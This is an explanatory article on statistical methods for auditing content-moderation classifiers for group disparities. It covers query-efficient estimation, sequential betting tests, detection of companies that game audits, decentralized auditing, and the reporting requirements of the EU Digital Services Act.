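| Bias in Bios, stratified | 0.058 | 0.043 | 0.025 |

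A simpler active method did better than BAFA on Bias in Bios after both 100 queries (0.043) and 1,000 queries (0.012). It used Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model predicts which queries will be most useful, and did not calculate bounds. Hartmann and colleagues also tried adding Bayesian optimisation to BAFA's disagreement rule. This version needed 256 queries to reach an error of 0.02 on CivilComments and 356 on Bias in Bios, so the extra complexity did not help.

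These errors are averages, and a single audit can easily do worse. If the errors follow a normal distribution around zero, a mean error of 0.02 corresponds to a 95 percent margin of about ±0.05. That is precise enough to establish a gap of 0.14, but not one of 0.02 to 0.045. The 0.05 target on Bias in Bios is even less informative, because an auditor could meet it by sending no queries and guessing that the gap was zero.

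### Can the auditor tell when to stop?

The query counts in the tests depend on knowing the true gap, which Hartmann and colleagues had calculated from the whole pool. A real auditor would not know this gap and would have to use BAFA's bounds to decide when to stop. The paper's settings list this stopping rule as "not used", so the tests do not show that an auditor could have stopped after 144 queries.

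The bounds were probably too wide for an auditor to stop early. In tuning runs with the same settings as the CivilComments test, they were still 0.18 apart on average at the end. Half of that distance is 0.09, so an auditor waiting for it to fall to 0.02 would usually have used up the whole budget. The distance also depended on how long the surrogates trained. For the version with Bayesian optimisation, it averaged 0.009 after eight passes of training per round and 0.139 after ten. A true bound would not depend on training time. If training stops before it finds the most extreme surrogates, the interval is too narrow.

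The bounds were also unreliable on Bias in Bios, where the true gap lay between them in only 33.3 percent of rounds, compared with 95.4 percent on CivilComments. When the gap lay outside the bounds, it was about 0.014 away on average, which is large for a gap of 0.02 to 0.045. Hartmann and colleagues therefore advise against treating the bounds as a guarantee when the surrogate and the audited model have different architectures, which an outside auditor often cannot know.

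For now, an auditor using BAFA should fix the number of queries in advance and use some of them on randomly chosen posts. With those answers, the auditor can check how well the surrogates predict scores they were not trained on, and can also estimate the gap without relying on the surrogates, though less precisely.

### Queries, labels and computing time

Queries are the cheapest part of many audits. At a 2025 price of $0.40 per thousand calls, the 5,956 queries for stratified sampling cost $2.38. BAFA's 144 queries cost $0.06, which saves $2.32.

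BAFA needs at least as many labels as stratified sampling, and can need many more. Stratified sampling needs labels only for the posts the auditor queries, but BAFA needs them for the whole pool because it uses them to calculate each surrogate's AUC gap. At 20 cents a label, labelling 50,000 posts for BAFA would cost $10,000, compared with about $1,200 for the 5,956 posts in the stratified sample.

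A smaller pool would reduce that cost but make BAFA less useful. BAFA estimates the gap in the pool, and the pool is only a sample of what people post on the platform. If the auditor can afford to label just 6,000 posts, sending all of them to the classifier costs $2.40 and gives the exact gap in that pool without surrogates. BAFA is therefore most useful when a large labelled dataset already exists.

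A shortage of suitable posts can matter more than the price of queries, as Hartmann and colleagues' 2024 audit of four moderation services shows. The audit used 121,800 texts from four datasets. Sending every text to each service once would take about 487,000 queries, which would cost about $195 at $0.40 per thousand. But only 1,748 of the 14,000 HateXplain posts were part of the comparison between groups, and cheaper queries would not have made that sample larger.

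BAFA also uses a lot of computing time, mostly to train the two surrogates that give the bounds. On CivilComments, it took about 40 seconds of GPU time per query, so 144 queries would take about 1.6 hours. At an assumed price of $1 per GPU-hour, that would cost $1.60, most of the $2.32 saved. A complete run of about 1,200 queries took 4 to 6 hours, which at that price would cost more than all the stratified queries.

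Hartmann and colleagues suggest that audits could use less computation by retraining the surrogates less often and starting each round from the previous round's surrogates. They also tried DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters to BERT's 110 million. It reached an error of 0.02 after about 200 queries, but that result comes from only three runs.

### When fewer queries matter

Even if queries are cheap, a rate limit can restrict how many an auditor can send. If a service accepts one query per second, the 5,956 queries for stratified sampling take about 1.7 hours, about as long as BAFA needs to choose and send 144. If it accepts only 1,000 a day, stratified sampling takes six days, while BAFA still takes an afternoon. This difference could be important if the company changes its classifier every week.

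Savings also grow with the price of a query and the number of comparisons. The table is for a hypothetical auditor who compares ten groups with a reference group in each of 20 languages every month, or 2,400 comparisons a year. It uses the CivilComments query counts and an assumed price of 2 cents per call for an expensive LLM moderator.

| Audit | Stratified queries | BAFA queries | BAFA queries and GPU time |
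|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison at $0.40 per thousand calls | $2.38 | $0.06 | $1.64 |
| One comparison at 2 cents per call | $119 | $2.88 | $4.46 |
| 2,400 comparisons at $0.40 per thousand calls | $5,718 | $138 | $3,940 |
| 2,400 comparisons at 2 cents per call | $285,888 | $6,912 | $10,714 |

BAFA saves less than $2,000 a year on the cheap service, which would hardly cover the cost of the engineering, but about $275,000 on the LLM moderator. With the query counts from Bias in Bios, which are probably more realistic, queries to the LLM moderator for one comparison would cost $35 with stratified sampling and $6.80 with BAFA, still a useful saving over thousands of comparisons.

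These figures exclude labels, which the auditor would need for every group and language. The auditor can label a pool of posts once and query it every month, which spreads the labeling work across audits, although reusing the same posts creates other problems. Auditors can also save queries by pooling them, and with stratified sampling they can use one set of answers about the reference group for all ten comparisons in a language.

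It is also uncertain whether BAFA would work as well in other languages. Both tests used English text and an English surrogate. An auditor working in Kiswahili or Quechua would first need a surrogate that handles that language well.

### Fourier-based auditing and cross-group queries

Other active methods work mainly on tabular data, in which each item is a fixed list of features, such as a loan applicant's age and income. Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, describe a classifier as a weighted sum of simple functions of its features, much as a Fourier series describes a sound as a sum of pure tones. For example, suppose a classifier flags every post that contains an identity term or a slur. Let a be +1 if the post contains an identity term and −1 if it does not, and let b do the same for a slur. The classifier is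 then:

h = ½ + ½a + ½b − ½ab

Here h is +1 when the classifier flags a post and −1 when it doesn't. If half of the posts contain an identity term and, independently, half contain a slur, the weight on a equals the difference in flagging rates. The classifier flags all posts with an identity term and half of those without one, so the difference is ½.

Twenty features have more than a million possible combinations, each with its own weight, so the auditor looks only for combinations with large weights. The auditor starts with all the combinations and splits them by whether they include a particular feature. The auditor then uses queries to estimate the sum of the squared weights in each part, discards parts with a small sum, and keeps splitting the rest until each remaining part contains one combination.

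Ajarra and colleagues tested this method on three tabular datasets, with three types of model each. It estimated demographic parity more accurately than random sampling in all nine cases, by margins that ranged from very large (an error of 0.006 compared with 0.077) to slight (0.120 compared with 0.127). In theory, the number of queries it needs to estimate group disparities still grows in proportion to 1/ε², as it does for random sampling. Posts also have no natural short list of features. An auditor could define some, such as slurs, negation and quotation marks, but would miss disparities that depend on anything else in the text.

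*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents ALeBi, a method in which each query contains one item from every group and the company returns only the differences between its decisions. If the company flags the item from group A but not the one from group B, the answer is +1, and if it treats both the same, the answer is 0. The average of these answers is the difference between the two groups' flagging rates, however the auditor pairs the items.

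Showing the auditor only the differences between decisions, and not the decisions themselves, makes the company's model harder to copy. A company worried about copying might be more willing to allow such an audit. But the company would have to build a special interface, since ordinary moderation services return a separate answer for each post. An auditor could send the posts separately and calculate the differences, but that takes at least two queries for each comparison and reveals the individual decisions.

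In tests on tabular data, ALeBi was generally more accurate than direct sampling after 1,000 of these combined queries. It also had a smaller error than Yan and Zhang's method on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, but both errors were below 0.0001, so the difference doesn't matter in practice.

A second version of ALeBi is designed for companies that falsify some answers to hide a disparity. It replaces each query with several queries about similar items and uses the most common answer. On COMPAS, when the company could falsify each answer with 40 percent probability, the error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021. This works if the classifier treats most similar items alike. With posts, changing one word can turn an insult into counter-speech, so an auditor would first have to show that the supposedly similar posts should get the same decision.

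## How can an audit be repeated without losing its validity?

Suppose an auditor measures a false positive rate of 3.8 percent for a language group in January and 7.4 percent in June. The company may have made its classifier worse, but the rise could also come from a change in what people posted or from chance. To interpret the rise, the auditor has to distinguish between these explanations and check that the company hasn't prepared for the test.

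### Four changes that can move a result

The company may have retrained or replaced the model, or kept it but moved the threshold or rewritten the policy. People may have started using words in new ways, or the mix of posts may have shifted towards kinds that the classifier always handled badly.

An auditor needs two sets of posts to tell changes in the moderation system from changes in what people write. The first set stays the same in every test, so if the system's answers change, the system has changed. The second is a fresh sample of current posts, labelled anew each time, so its results reflect both kinds of change.

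| What changed | Answers on the fixed set | Results on the fresh sample |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Scores change, and decisions usually flip in both directions | Error rates usually change |
| Threshold | Scores stay the same, and decisions flip in one direction only | One error rate rises and the other falls |
| Written policy (for an LLM) | Scores and decisions change, and some labels go out of date | Error rates depend on which policy the labels follow |
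| Language | No change | Error rates change within one kind of post |
| Mix of content | No change | The overall rate changes, but the rate for each kind of post does not |

In January, 90 percent of the group's acceptable posts were ordinary conversation and 10 percent were counter-speech. The classifier wrongly flagged 2 percent of the ordinary conversation and 20 percent of the counter-speech, for an overall rate of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 percent. If a political scandal raised the share of counter-speech to 30 percent by June, the same classifier would wrongly flag 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 7.4 percent. Reweighting the June posts to January's mix would bring the rate back to 3.8 percent.

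The rate would also be 7.4 percent if the mix stayed the same but the classifier now wrongly flagged 6 percent of ordinary posts, perhaps because a phrase it treats as abusive had become a friendly greeting. Reweighting would not lower that rate. If the classifier's answers on the fixed set had also stayed the same, the likely cause would be new language. In both cases users experience more wrongful removals, so the auditor should publish the unadjusted rate too.

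Labellers can also change their standards, as Meta's reviewers did when the company retrained them. To detect this, the auditor can mix some old posts into each new batch without telling the labellers. After a policy change, the auditor should relabel the fixed set under the new policy and report results under both sets of labels.

### Hosted classifiers change without notice

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) showed in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* how much a hosted classifier can change. In February 2023 they sent Perspective about 99,000 short texts that other researchers had scored with it in 2020. The number scoring above 0.5 for toxicity fell from 21,744 to 11,676, or by 46 percent (the paper says 49). About 10,000 texts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. An auditor who saw only the labels could have concluded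 from those 232 that a higher threshold did not explain all the changes, because raising a threshold cannot turn a non-toxic text toxic.

The changes also affected comparisons between other systems. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, used Perspective to score the models' output. When HELM was only about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same output, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place out of 37. They recommend rescoring a control set whenever a benchmark adds a model, and rescoring everything if the control scores have changed.

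Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) accept in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw had good reason to retrain Perspective, since slurs and coded language evolve, but they object that Jigsaw did so without version numbers or a change log. OpenAI's moderation service has a similar weakness, because customers use a single name, "omni-moderation-latest", and the model behind it may change. An auditor should therefore record the date, threshold and any version number with every result.

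According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will shut down after December 31, 2026, and the company will not help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 50 that used it to measure online discussion. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to rescore old posts with Perspective, so a difference between a 2021 score and a 2026 score may be impossible to explain. Until then, researchers with a running series can score the same recent posts with both Perspective and a replacement, and use the overlap to link the two series.

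Hartmann and colleagues have also released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use the scores to compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts, but not on new ones. The release contains record numbers instead of the texts, and some original posts may no longer be available.

### Twelve tests, one false alarm

Testing repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm in the same way as testing many groups does. If an auditor tests a new sample every month at the 5 percent level and there is no disparity, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46 percent. With weekly tests it is 93 percent. An auditor who adds each month's posts to the earlier ones and retests the total has a lower risk, about 19 percent after ten equally spaced tests, but the risk keeps growing with further tests.

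The Bonferroni correction keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5 percent if the auditor fixes the number of tests in advance. With 12 tests, each has a significance level of 0.42 percent, and distinguishing false positive rates of 5 and 8 percent takes about 1,850 acceptable posts per group each month instead of 1,060. If the audit has no planned end, the auditor can halve the level after every test, but the twelfth test then has a level of about 0.001 percent and would miss almost all real differences between groups.

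*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) compares both approaches with its own method on credit, census and insurance data. Repeated tests without a correction produced far too many false alarms. In the few cases where these tests found a real disparity faster than the paper's method, their false alarm rate was above 50 percent. Tests with the halving rule usually kept false alarms down but were slow to find real disparities.

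### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval is valid for one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each observation, with a guarantee that covers the whole series:

Probability that every interval in the series contains the true rate ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 0.05, the auditor can look after every post and stop at any time, and the chance that any interval was ever wrong is at most 5 percent. Maneriker, Burley and Parthasarathy (2023), in *Online Fairness Auditing through Iterative Refinement*, use intervals that extend this far on either side of the observed rate after t observations:

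√{[0.6 × ln(log₁.₁ t + 1) + (5/9) × ln(24/δ)] ÷ t}

For δ = 0.05, that is 7.8 percentage points after 1,000 posts, 2.5 after 10,000 and 0.8 after 100,000. An ordinary interval for a false positive rate of 5 percent would extend only 0.4 points after 10,000 posts. The formula has to work for any rate, including rates near 50 percent, where results vary most, so its intervals are wider than necessary for the low rates common in moderation.

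Maneriker and colleagues narrow the intervals slightly by dividing the permitted error probability unevenly between groups. In their example, with 1,550 observations of one group and 310 of the other, the two half-widths must add up to no more than 0.2. The sum is 0.2004 if each group gets an error probability of 5 percent, but 0.1996 if the large group gets 3 percent and the small one 7 percent. The researchers write that the group with more observations should get the larger share, but their formula implies the opposite.

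### Testing by betting

Chugg and colleagues' method treats the audit as a series of bets that the classifier is unfair. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1. At each step, the auditor draws one new acceptable post from each group, bets part of the stake that the classifier will flag the post from group B and not the one from group A, and then sends both posts:

W(t) = W(t − 1) × [1 + λ × (b − a)]

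W is the stake. The value b is 1 if the classifier flags the post from group B and 0 otherwise, and a is the same for group A. The auditor must choose λ, the share of the stake at risk, before seeing a and b. If the false positive rates are equal, the bets gain nothing on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To keep the false alarm rate to at most 5 percent, the auditor therefore raises the alarm when the stake reaches 20.

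In the invented run below, the auditor draws 200 pairs a month and bets a quarter of the stake on each one. The stake grows by 25 percent when the classifier flags only the post from group B, shrinks by 25 percent when it flags only the post from group A, and otherwise stays the same.

| Month | Pairs with only B flagged | Pairs with only A flagged | Stake at end of month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 14 | 10 | 1.28 |
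| February | 16 | 9 | 3.42 |
| March | 12 | 11 | 2.10 |
| April | 17 | 8 | 9.33 |
| May | 16 | 9 | 24.90 |

The alarm comes in May, after 1,000 pairs. No single month's result would have been significant at the 5 percent level (April's comes closest, with a p-value of 0.11), but the stake combines the evidence from all five months.

Betting the same share every time works badly if a disparity appears late. After 1,000 pairs in which both groups had a false positive rate of 5 percent, the stake would typically have shrunk to about 0.05, so it would have to grow 400-fold to reach 20. Chugg and colleagues start with λ at zero and adjust it after each result, never risking more than half the stake. The bets stay small while the results show no sign of a gap, and they can go in either direction. In one experiment, the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The method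 detected the change and kept false alarms within the limit, while the tests with the halving rule sometimes exceeded it.

If the auditor promised to report only gaps above a tolerance ε, the bet becomes 1 + λ × (b − a − ε). The auditor runs a second bet in the other direction and raises the alarm when either stake reaches 2/α, which is 40 for α = 0.05. The expected waiting time grows roughly with 1 ÷ (gap − ε)², so a tolerance delays the alarm, much as it increases the sample needed for a single audit.

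The guarantee requires new posts at every step. If the auditor fed the fixed set into the bet every month, a chance difference in January would count again in February and March, and that repetition alone could raise the alarm. The auditor therefore uses the fresh sample to test for a disparity and the fixed set to help explain changes.

A classifier that triggers no alarm has not necessarily passed the audit. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tests for compliance and violation at the same time and stops when the evidence for either is strong enough. When the true gap was close to the tolerance, the audits often ran out of queries without a verdict. The stopping limits have no proven error rate, so an auditor who wants a guarantee should use a confidence sequence for the gap and apply the same tolerance rule as in a single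 audit.

### Alarm levels for many groups

An auditor who monitors k comparisons at once can keep the overall false alarm rate at α by raising each alarm level from 1/α to k/α. With 20 comparisons and α = 0.05, each stake must reach 400 instead of 20. Stakes grow exponentially when there is a real gap, so reaching 400 takes only about twice as long as reaching 20.

*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) studies ways to combine the stakes instead. Multiplying them works very well when many groups have small disparities. If 20 stakes have each reached 1.25, their product is 87, well above the alarm level of 20, though none is close to an alarm on its own. But the product can miss a large disparity in one group if the other stakes have shrunk. Averaging the stakes works better when only a few groups have disparities.

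These combined tests show that something is wrong, but not which group it affects. An auditor who wants to name a group should use the k/α level for that group. Multiplying also requires separate posts for each comparison, so it is not valid if every group is compared with the same posts from one reference group. Averaging is valid whether or not the comparisons share posts.

### How often to test

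With a betting test, checking the results more often doesn't increase the false alarm rate, so the schedule can depend on cost. Sending a fixed set of 1,000 posts every day costs about $146 a year at $0.40 per thousand calls. Fresh posts need new labels, so sampling them monthly or quarterly is more realistic.

The daily run can then trigger a larger test. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same post, any changed answer means the system has changed. An LLM's answers can vary from run to run, so the auditor first has to measure the normal variation. If an average of 5 decisions in 1,000 differ from the reference run and the differences are independent, an alarm set at 16 differences would go off by chance on about one day in 14,500, which is a 2.5 percent risk of a false alarm over a year.

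Other sensible triggers are an announced model or policy update, an election or outbreak of violence that changes what people post, and a sudden increase in complaints. After a trigger, the auditor should draw a random sample of current posts, not just test the ones people complained about. After a major update, it can make sense to restart the betting test so that losses from the old model do not delay an alarm about the new one. But each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so the auditor should divide the permitted false-alarm rate among all the runs. With an original run and five planned restarts, α = 0.05 becomes 0.0083 for each run, and the alarm level rises from 20 to 120.

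A plan can be short: "We will send the fixed set every day and test 200 new acceptable posts per language every month. We will raise an alarm about a language when its stake reaches 400. If 16 or more decisions on the fixed set change, we will draw the next monthly sample within a week."

### Hidden and rotating test posts

If an auditor publishes the test posts, a company can train on them, deliberately or by accident when it collects data from the web. The classifier then improves on the test without improving for users. Keeping the posts secret helps only until the auditor sends them to the classifier, because the company can store every query it receives.

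Replacing some of the test posts regularly limits the damage from reusing them. For example, an auditor with 1,200 posts could retire and publish 100 randomly chosen ones each month and replace them with new posts. Consecutive tests would still share 1,100 posts, enough to detect a change in the model, and outsiders could check the published posts and labels. The auditor can also keep sending some of the published posts to the classifier. If the error rate on those falls from 8 to 2 percent while the rate on unpublished posts stays at 8, the company has probably trained on the published ones. As a further check, the auditor can keep a reserve of posts it has never sent, but each can be used this way only once.

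Companies can also react to an audit's questions instead of training on them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's Ad Library, a public search tool for advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, repeatedly ran the same searches, and deleted the ads it found. The regulators' searches then made the platform look better than it was.

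### Are the answers genuine?

A company that recognises an audit could give the auditor different answers from the ones it gives users. Godinot and colleagues calculate that in an audit of 400 posts, half from each group, changing only two answers can reduce the measured gap in flagging rates by one percentage point.

One defence is to include check items, which are posts whose true answers the auditor already knows, for example from querying the public service as an ordinary customer. The chance of catching a company that changes m of n answers is:

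1 − (1 − q × m ÷ n)ᵏ

Here k is the number of check items, and q is the chance that the company fails to recognise a given check item. With two changed answers out of 400, five check items and q = 0.8, the resulting chance is only 2 percent.

Godinot and colleagues therefore propose hiding from the company which answers the auditor reads. The company first commits to its answers for a much larger set, such as 2,000 posts. The auditor then retrieves 400 of those answers through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking up entries without revealing which ones. By the paper's formula, changing 220 answers would be enough for the company to pass with 95 percent probability, and five check items would catch that many changes 37 percent of the time.

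This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the formula gives a number of changes that is enough to pass, but fewer could work. Ten changes would bring the gap in the whole set of 2,000 down to the tolerance, and the company would then pass about half the time. Since ten in 2,000 is the same proportion as two in 400, the chance of catching the company would still be 2 percent. In a test on the HateDay tweets, where the smaller language group made up 8 percent of the sample, the chance of detection stayed very small even with 50 check items. The method also needs the company's cooperation, so it mainly suits a regulator that can require that cooperation.

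A simpler check is to send the same posts at the same time from a known auditor's account and from several ordinary customer accounts. If 1,000 posts produce no mismatches, the true mismatch rate is probably below 0.3 percent. For an LLM whose output varies between runs, the auditor can compare the mismatch rate between accounts with the rate between two runs on one account.

Even genuine answers from a service may not match what happens on the platform. To check, an auditor can collect posts from volunteers, record whether the platform removed them, and send the same posts to the service. Some differences don't indicate a problem, because the platform may also use context, user reports and human reviewers. But if the service flags 3 percent of acceptable posts in both groups while the platform removes 3 percent of one group's and 9 percent of the other's, an audit of the service alone would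 miss the disparity. The comparison should use posts from the same week, because the model may have changed since older posts were moderated.

### Auditing together

Several organisations can share the work, so that no single account sends all the queries and each contributes posts it understands. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, address one danger of this arrangement, which is that a participant who secretly works for the company could invent results. In their system, Auditopus, each round has these steps:

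1. Each auditor sends 300 of its own posts to the classifier.
2. It shares only its running totals, which are the number of posts about each group and the number flagged. The posts stay private.
3. The auditors pass these signed totals on to one another, so there is no central organiser to trust.
4. Each auditor checks whether the others' new counts are consistent with their own earlier counts. If the largest deviation is S standard deviations (capped at 8), the new counts get a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + S)².
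5. Each auditor adds up the weighted counts and calculates the gap in flagging rates.

The check compares each auditor's new counts with their earlier ones because honest auditors can differ greatly from one another. A Muslim organisation and a gaming forum would hold very different posts, and a method that discards outliers might discard the most informative data. A dishonest auditor who keeps adjusting invented counts to cancel out the honest ones becomes inconsistent with their own earlier reports. For example, if an auditor first reports that the classifier flagged half of the posts about a group and then that it flagged all 150 new ones, the new count is about 12 standard deviations from what the first report predicts, so the new counts get a weight of 1/81.

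Biswas and colleagues tested the system with 20 honest auditors and up to 19 dishonest ones. The classifier, a small open model from 2024 called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, judged whether comments from Civil Comments were toxic. An attack succeeded if the auditors' combined estimate of the gap was 5 percentage points or less. The last three columns give the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Groups compared | Share of comments flagged | No defence | Median of auditors' rates | Auditopus |
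|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and Muslim | 20.8% and 43.6% | 95% | 42% | 0% |
| Christian and Jewish | 20.8% and 39.8% | 99% | 33% | 0% |
| Black and white | 47.6% and 53.7% | 97% | 68% | 78% |

Auditopus protected the verdict completely when the gap was large. It failed in the third comparison, where the gap was only about 1 point above the tolerance. Even with no dishonest auditors, it wrongly declared the classifier fair in half of those runs, because it also reduces the weight of honest counts that fluctuate by chance. Across the three comparisons, its estimates were off by an average of 3.4 points, compared with 15.6 without a defence.

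The only attackers in the experiments adjusted their counts every round. Under the paper's formula, a participant who invented the same counts every time would keep almost full weight, while an honest auditor whose counts varied by one standard deviation would keep only a quarter. Biswas and colleagues argue that a consistent attacker cannot cancel out the honest counts as they arrive, but they did not test such an attacker. If the posts are public, the auditors could guard against invented counts by rerunning a random sample of each other's queries.

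Auditopus measures gaps in flagging rates, but Biswas and colleagues note that the same method can compare error rates if the auditors have labels. They assume that the auditors' combined posts resemble what people send to the classifier, and that the company answers auditors as it answers everyone else. Spreading the queries over 20 organisations makes it harder for a company to single out the auditors, but they would still need check items or ordinary customer accounts to find out whether the company treats them differently.

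## What should an audit report publish?

An audit report should include enough detail for outsiders to check its results. It should give the counts behind each error rate, because a rate based on fewer posts is less certain. A false positive rate of 6.2 percent could mean 620 mistakes among 10,000 acceptable posts, with a 95 percent interval of 5.7 to 6.7 percent, or 5 mistakes among 81, with an interval of 2.7 to 13.6 percent. The report should also state which version of the classifier was tested, at what threshold and under which policy, how the auditor chose the posts, and who labelled them.

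### A specimen

Every name and number in this specimen is invented. It covers a classifier that hides harassing comments.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and date | Harassment classifier, version 4.1, queried 4–8 May 2026 |
| Threshold | The platform hides comments that score 0.85 or more |
| Policy | Harassment policy of 12 January 2025, full text attached |
| Sample | Public comments from April 2026, drawn at random in each language until the sample held 10,000 acceptable ones; only 148 Maltese comments were available |
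| Labels | Majority vote of three native speakers trained on the policy; individual votes in the data file |
| Main measure | Gap in false positive rate from German; a finding if the whole 95 percent interval is above 2 points |
| Changes since November 2025 | Version 4.1 replaced 4.0 in March; same threshold, policy and labelling method; the Polish gap was then 1.1 points (0.6–1.6) |
| Withheld | Comment texts, until the auditor stops using them as test items |

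| Language | Acceptable comments flagged | False positive rate (95% interval) | Violating comments missed | False negative rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 300 of 10,000 | 3.0% (2.7–3.4) | 92 of 612 | 15.0% (12.4–18.1) |
| Polish | 620 of 10,000 | 6.2% (5.7–6.7) | 94 of 588 | 16.0% (13.2–19.2) |
| Maltese | 9 of 140 | 6.4% (3.4–11.8) | 2 of 8 | 25.0% (7.1–59.1) |

The Polish gap is 3.2 points, with an interval of 2.6 to 3.8, so it counts as a finding. The Maltese gap is slightly larger, but its interval runs from 0.4 to 8.8, so the result is undecided. The report should still include the Maltese row, because otherwise readers might assume the auditor checked Maltese and found nothing wrong.

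Readers can also use the counts to answer their own questions. Someone who thinks only gaps above 3 points matter can see that the Polish result would not meet that standard. Someone who cares about precision can work out that 63 percent of the hidden German comments broke the rule (520 of 820), compared with 44 percent of the hidden Polish ones (494 of 1,114). Readers could not do this with a percentage alone, such as Meta's claim that its AI makes 13 percent fewer mistakes than people.

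### What the DSA requires

Article 15 of the DSA requires companies to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Article 42, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires very large platforms to report at least every six months and to give these indicators for each official language of the EU's member states.

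The law left the format open until *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the first reports in this format appeared in February 2026, and most of the largest services published a second round in August.

The template has fields for accuracy (the share of all decisions that are correct), precision, and recall, which is 100 percent minus the false negative rate. Companies must fill them in separately for each type of moderation system and for each of the 24 official languages. A German video with English subtitles counts as German if only its speech breaks a rule, and does not count towards any language if only its images do.

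None of the required breakdowns is by target group or author group. The instructions for the written part of the report only suggest that companies describe, "where possible", how errors vary between "control groups, such as demographic categories or types of products". The template has separate categories for abuse of women, but companies report only how many notices and actions fall into them, not how often their classifiers were wrong. A company can therefore comply without revealing how often it removes harmless posts by Muslims or misses abuse aimed at them. The language breakdown also leaves out widely spoken languages that are not official EU languages, such as Arabic and Turkish.

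The template also falls well short of the specimen on other points.

| What a reader needs | What the template requires |
|---|---|
| System version and date | The type of system and the six-month period, but no version |
| Threshold | A written description of the system's "parameters" |
| Policy text | No field |
| Sampling method and label source | A written description of how the company calculated the figures |
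| Counts behind each rate | No field for the number of items tested or mistakes found |
| Intervals | No field |
| Groups too small to judge | No field |
| Changes since the last report | A description of changes that affect how the company calculates its figures |

Each written answer can have up to 5,000 characters, so a company has room to add most of the missing details voluntarily.

A more basic problem is the instruction to report recall "for automatically removed content". Nobody can calculate recall from removed content alone, because the violations a classifier missed are still on the platform. Each company has to choose some other sample, and the template does not specify which.

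### The first reports from eight platforms

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first template reports of the eight largest social media platforms in the EU, which cover the second half of 2025, with the Commission's instructions and with 630 million entries in the DSA Transparency Database. Platforms must record each decision to restrict content, and the reason for it, in this database.

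The table gives the overall figures that the platforms reported for their automated moderation. The last two columns are not in the study. They follow from the other three if a platform calculated all of its figures on a single sample, because then:

share of sample that is violating = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

The false positive rate then follows from Chouldechova's formula. Rounding in the published figures makes both columns approximate.

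| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied violating share of sample | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less | Under 0.1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less | Under 0.1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% | 0.1% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% | 11% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible | Impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% | 62% |
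| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% | 0.6% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% | Under 0.1% |

The platforms seem to have tested their systems on very different samples, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Even allowing for rounding, TikTok's figures would fit a sample in which almost everything broke the rules and the system wrongly flagged well over a third of the few acceptable items. The sample probably consisted mostly of content that TikTok's systems had already picked out as suspicious, so this doesn't mean that TikTok removes that share of ordinary posts.

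Snapchat's reported recall of 95 percent, precision of 94 percent and accuracy of 84 percent cannot all describe one sample under the standard definition of accuracy. With that recall and precision, a classifier given 1,000 violating items catches 950, misses 50 and wrongly flags about 61 acceptable ones. That is 111 errors in 1,061 decisions, for an accuracy of about 90 percent, and any acceptable items it correctly left alone would raise that figure. Snapchat may have used different samples for different figures, or a different definition of accuracy.

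YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9 percent, but a system that flagged nothing would score about the same on a sample in which 1 percent of items broke the rules. The recall it reported for user content is also hard to believe. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative. If its precision and recall applied to all of these actions, it would have missed about 17 billion violating items in six months. It separately reported a recall of 99.96 percent for advertisements, so it probably measured recall differently for the two kinds of content.

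Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages, LinkedIn for 22 and X for only seven. (The study is inconsistent about LinkedIn, which it elsewhere describes as reporting by country.) Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube broke their figures down by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it does not generally track the language of content. Country is a poor substitute for language, because a figure for Belgium, for example, mixes Dutch, French and German.

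Facebook's and Instagram's reports give the fullest published accuracy figures by language. Trujillo and colleagues reproduce only the overall figures, so their study does not show how much accuracy differs between languages. Because the template has no field for sample sizes, a reader who found a lower recall for Maltese than for German could not tell from the required figures whether the difference was due to chance.

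### What counts as an error?

Companies also define errors differently. An older report by X, from before the template, represents the error rate by each country's number of appeals against removals and the number that succeeded. Meta's precision figure comes from relabelling a sample of the content it acted on.

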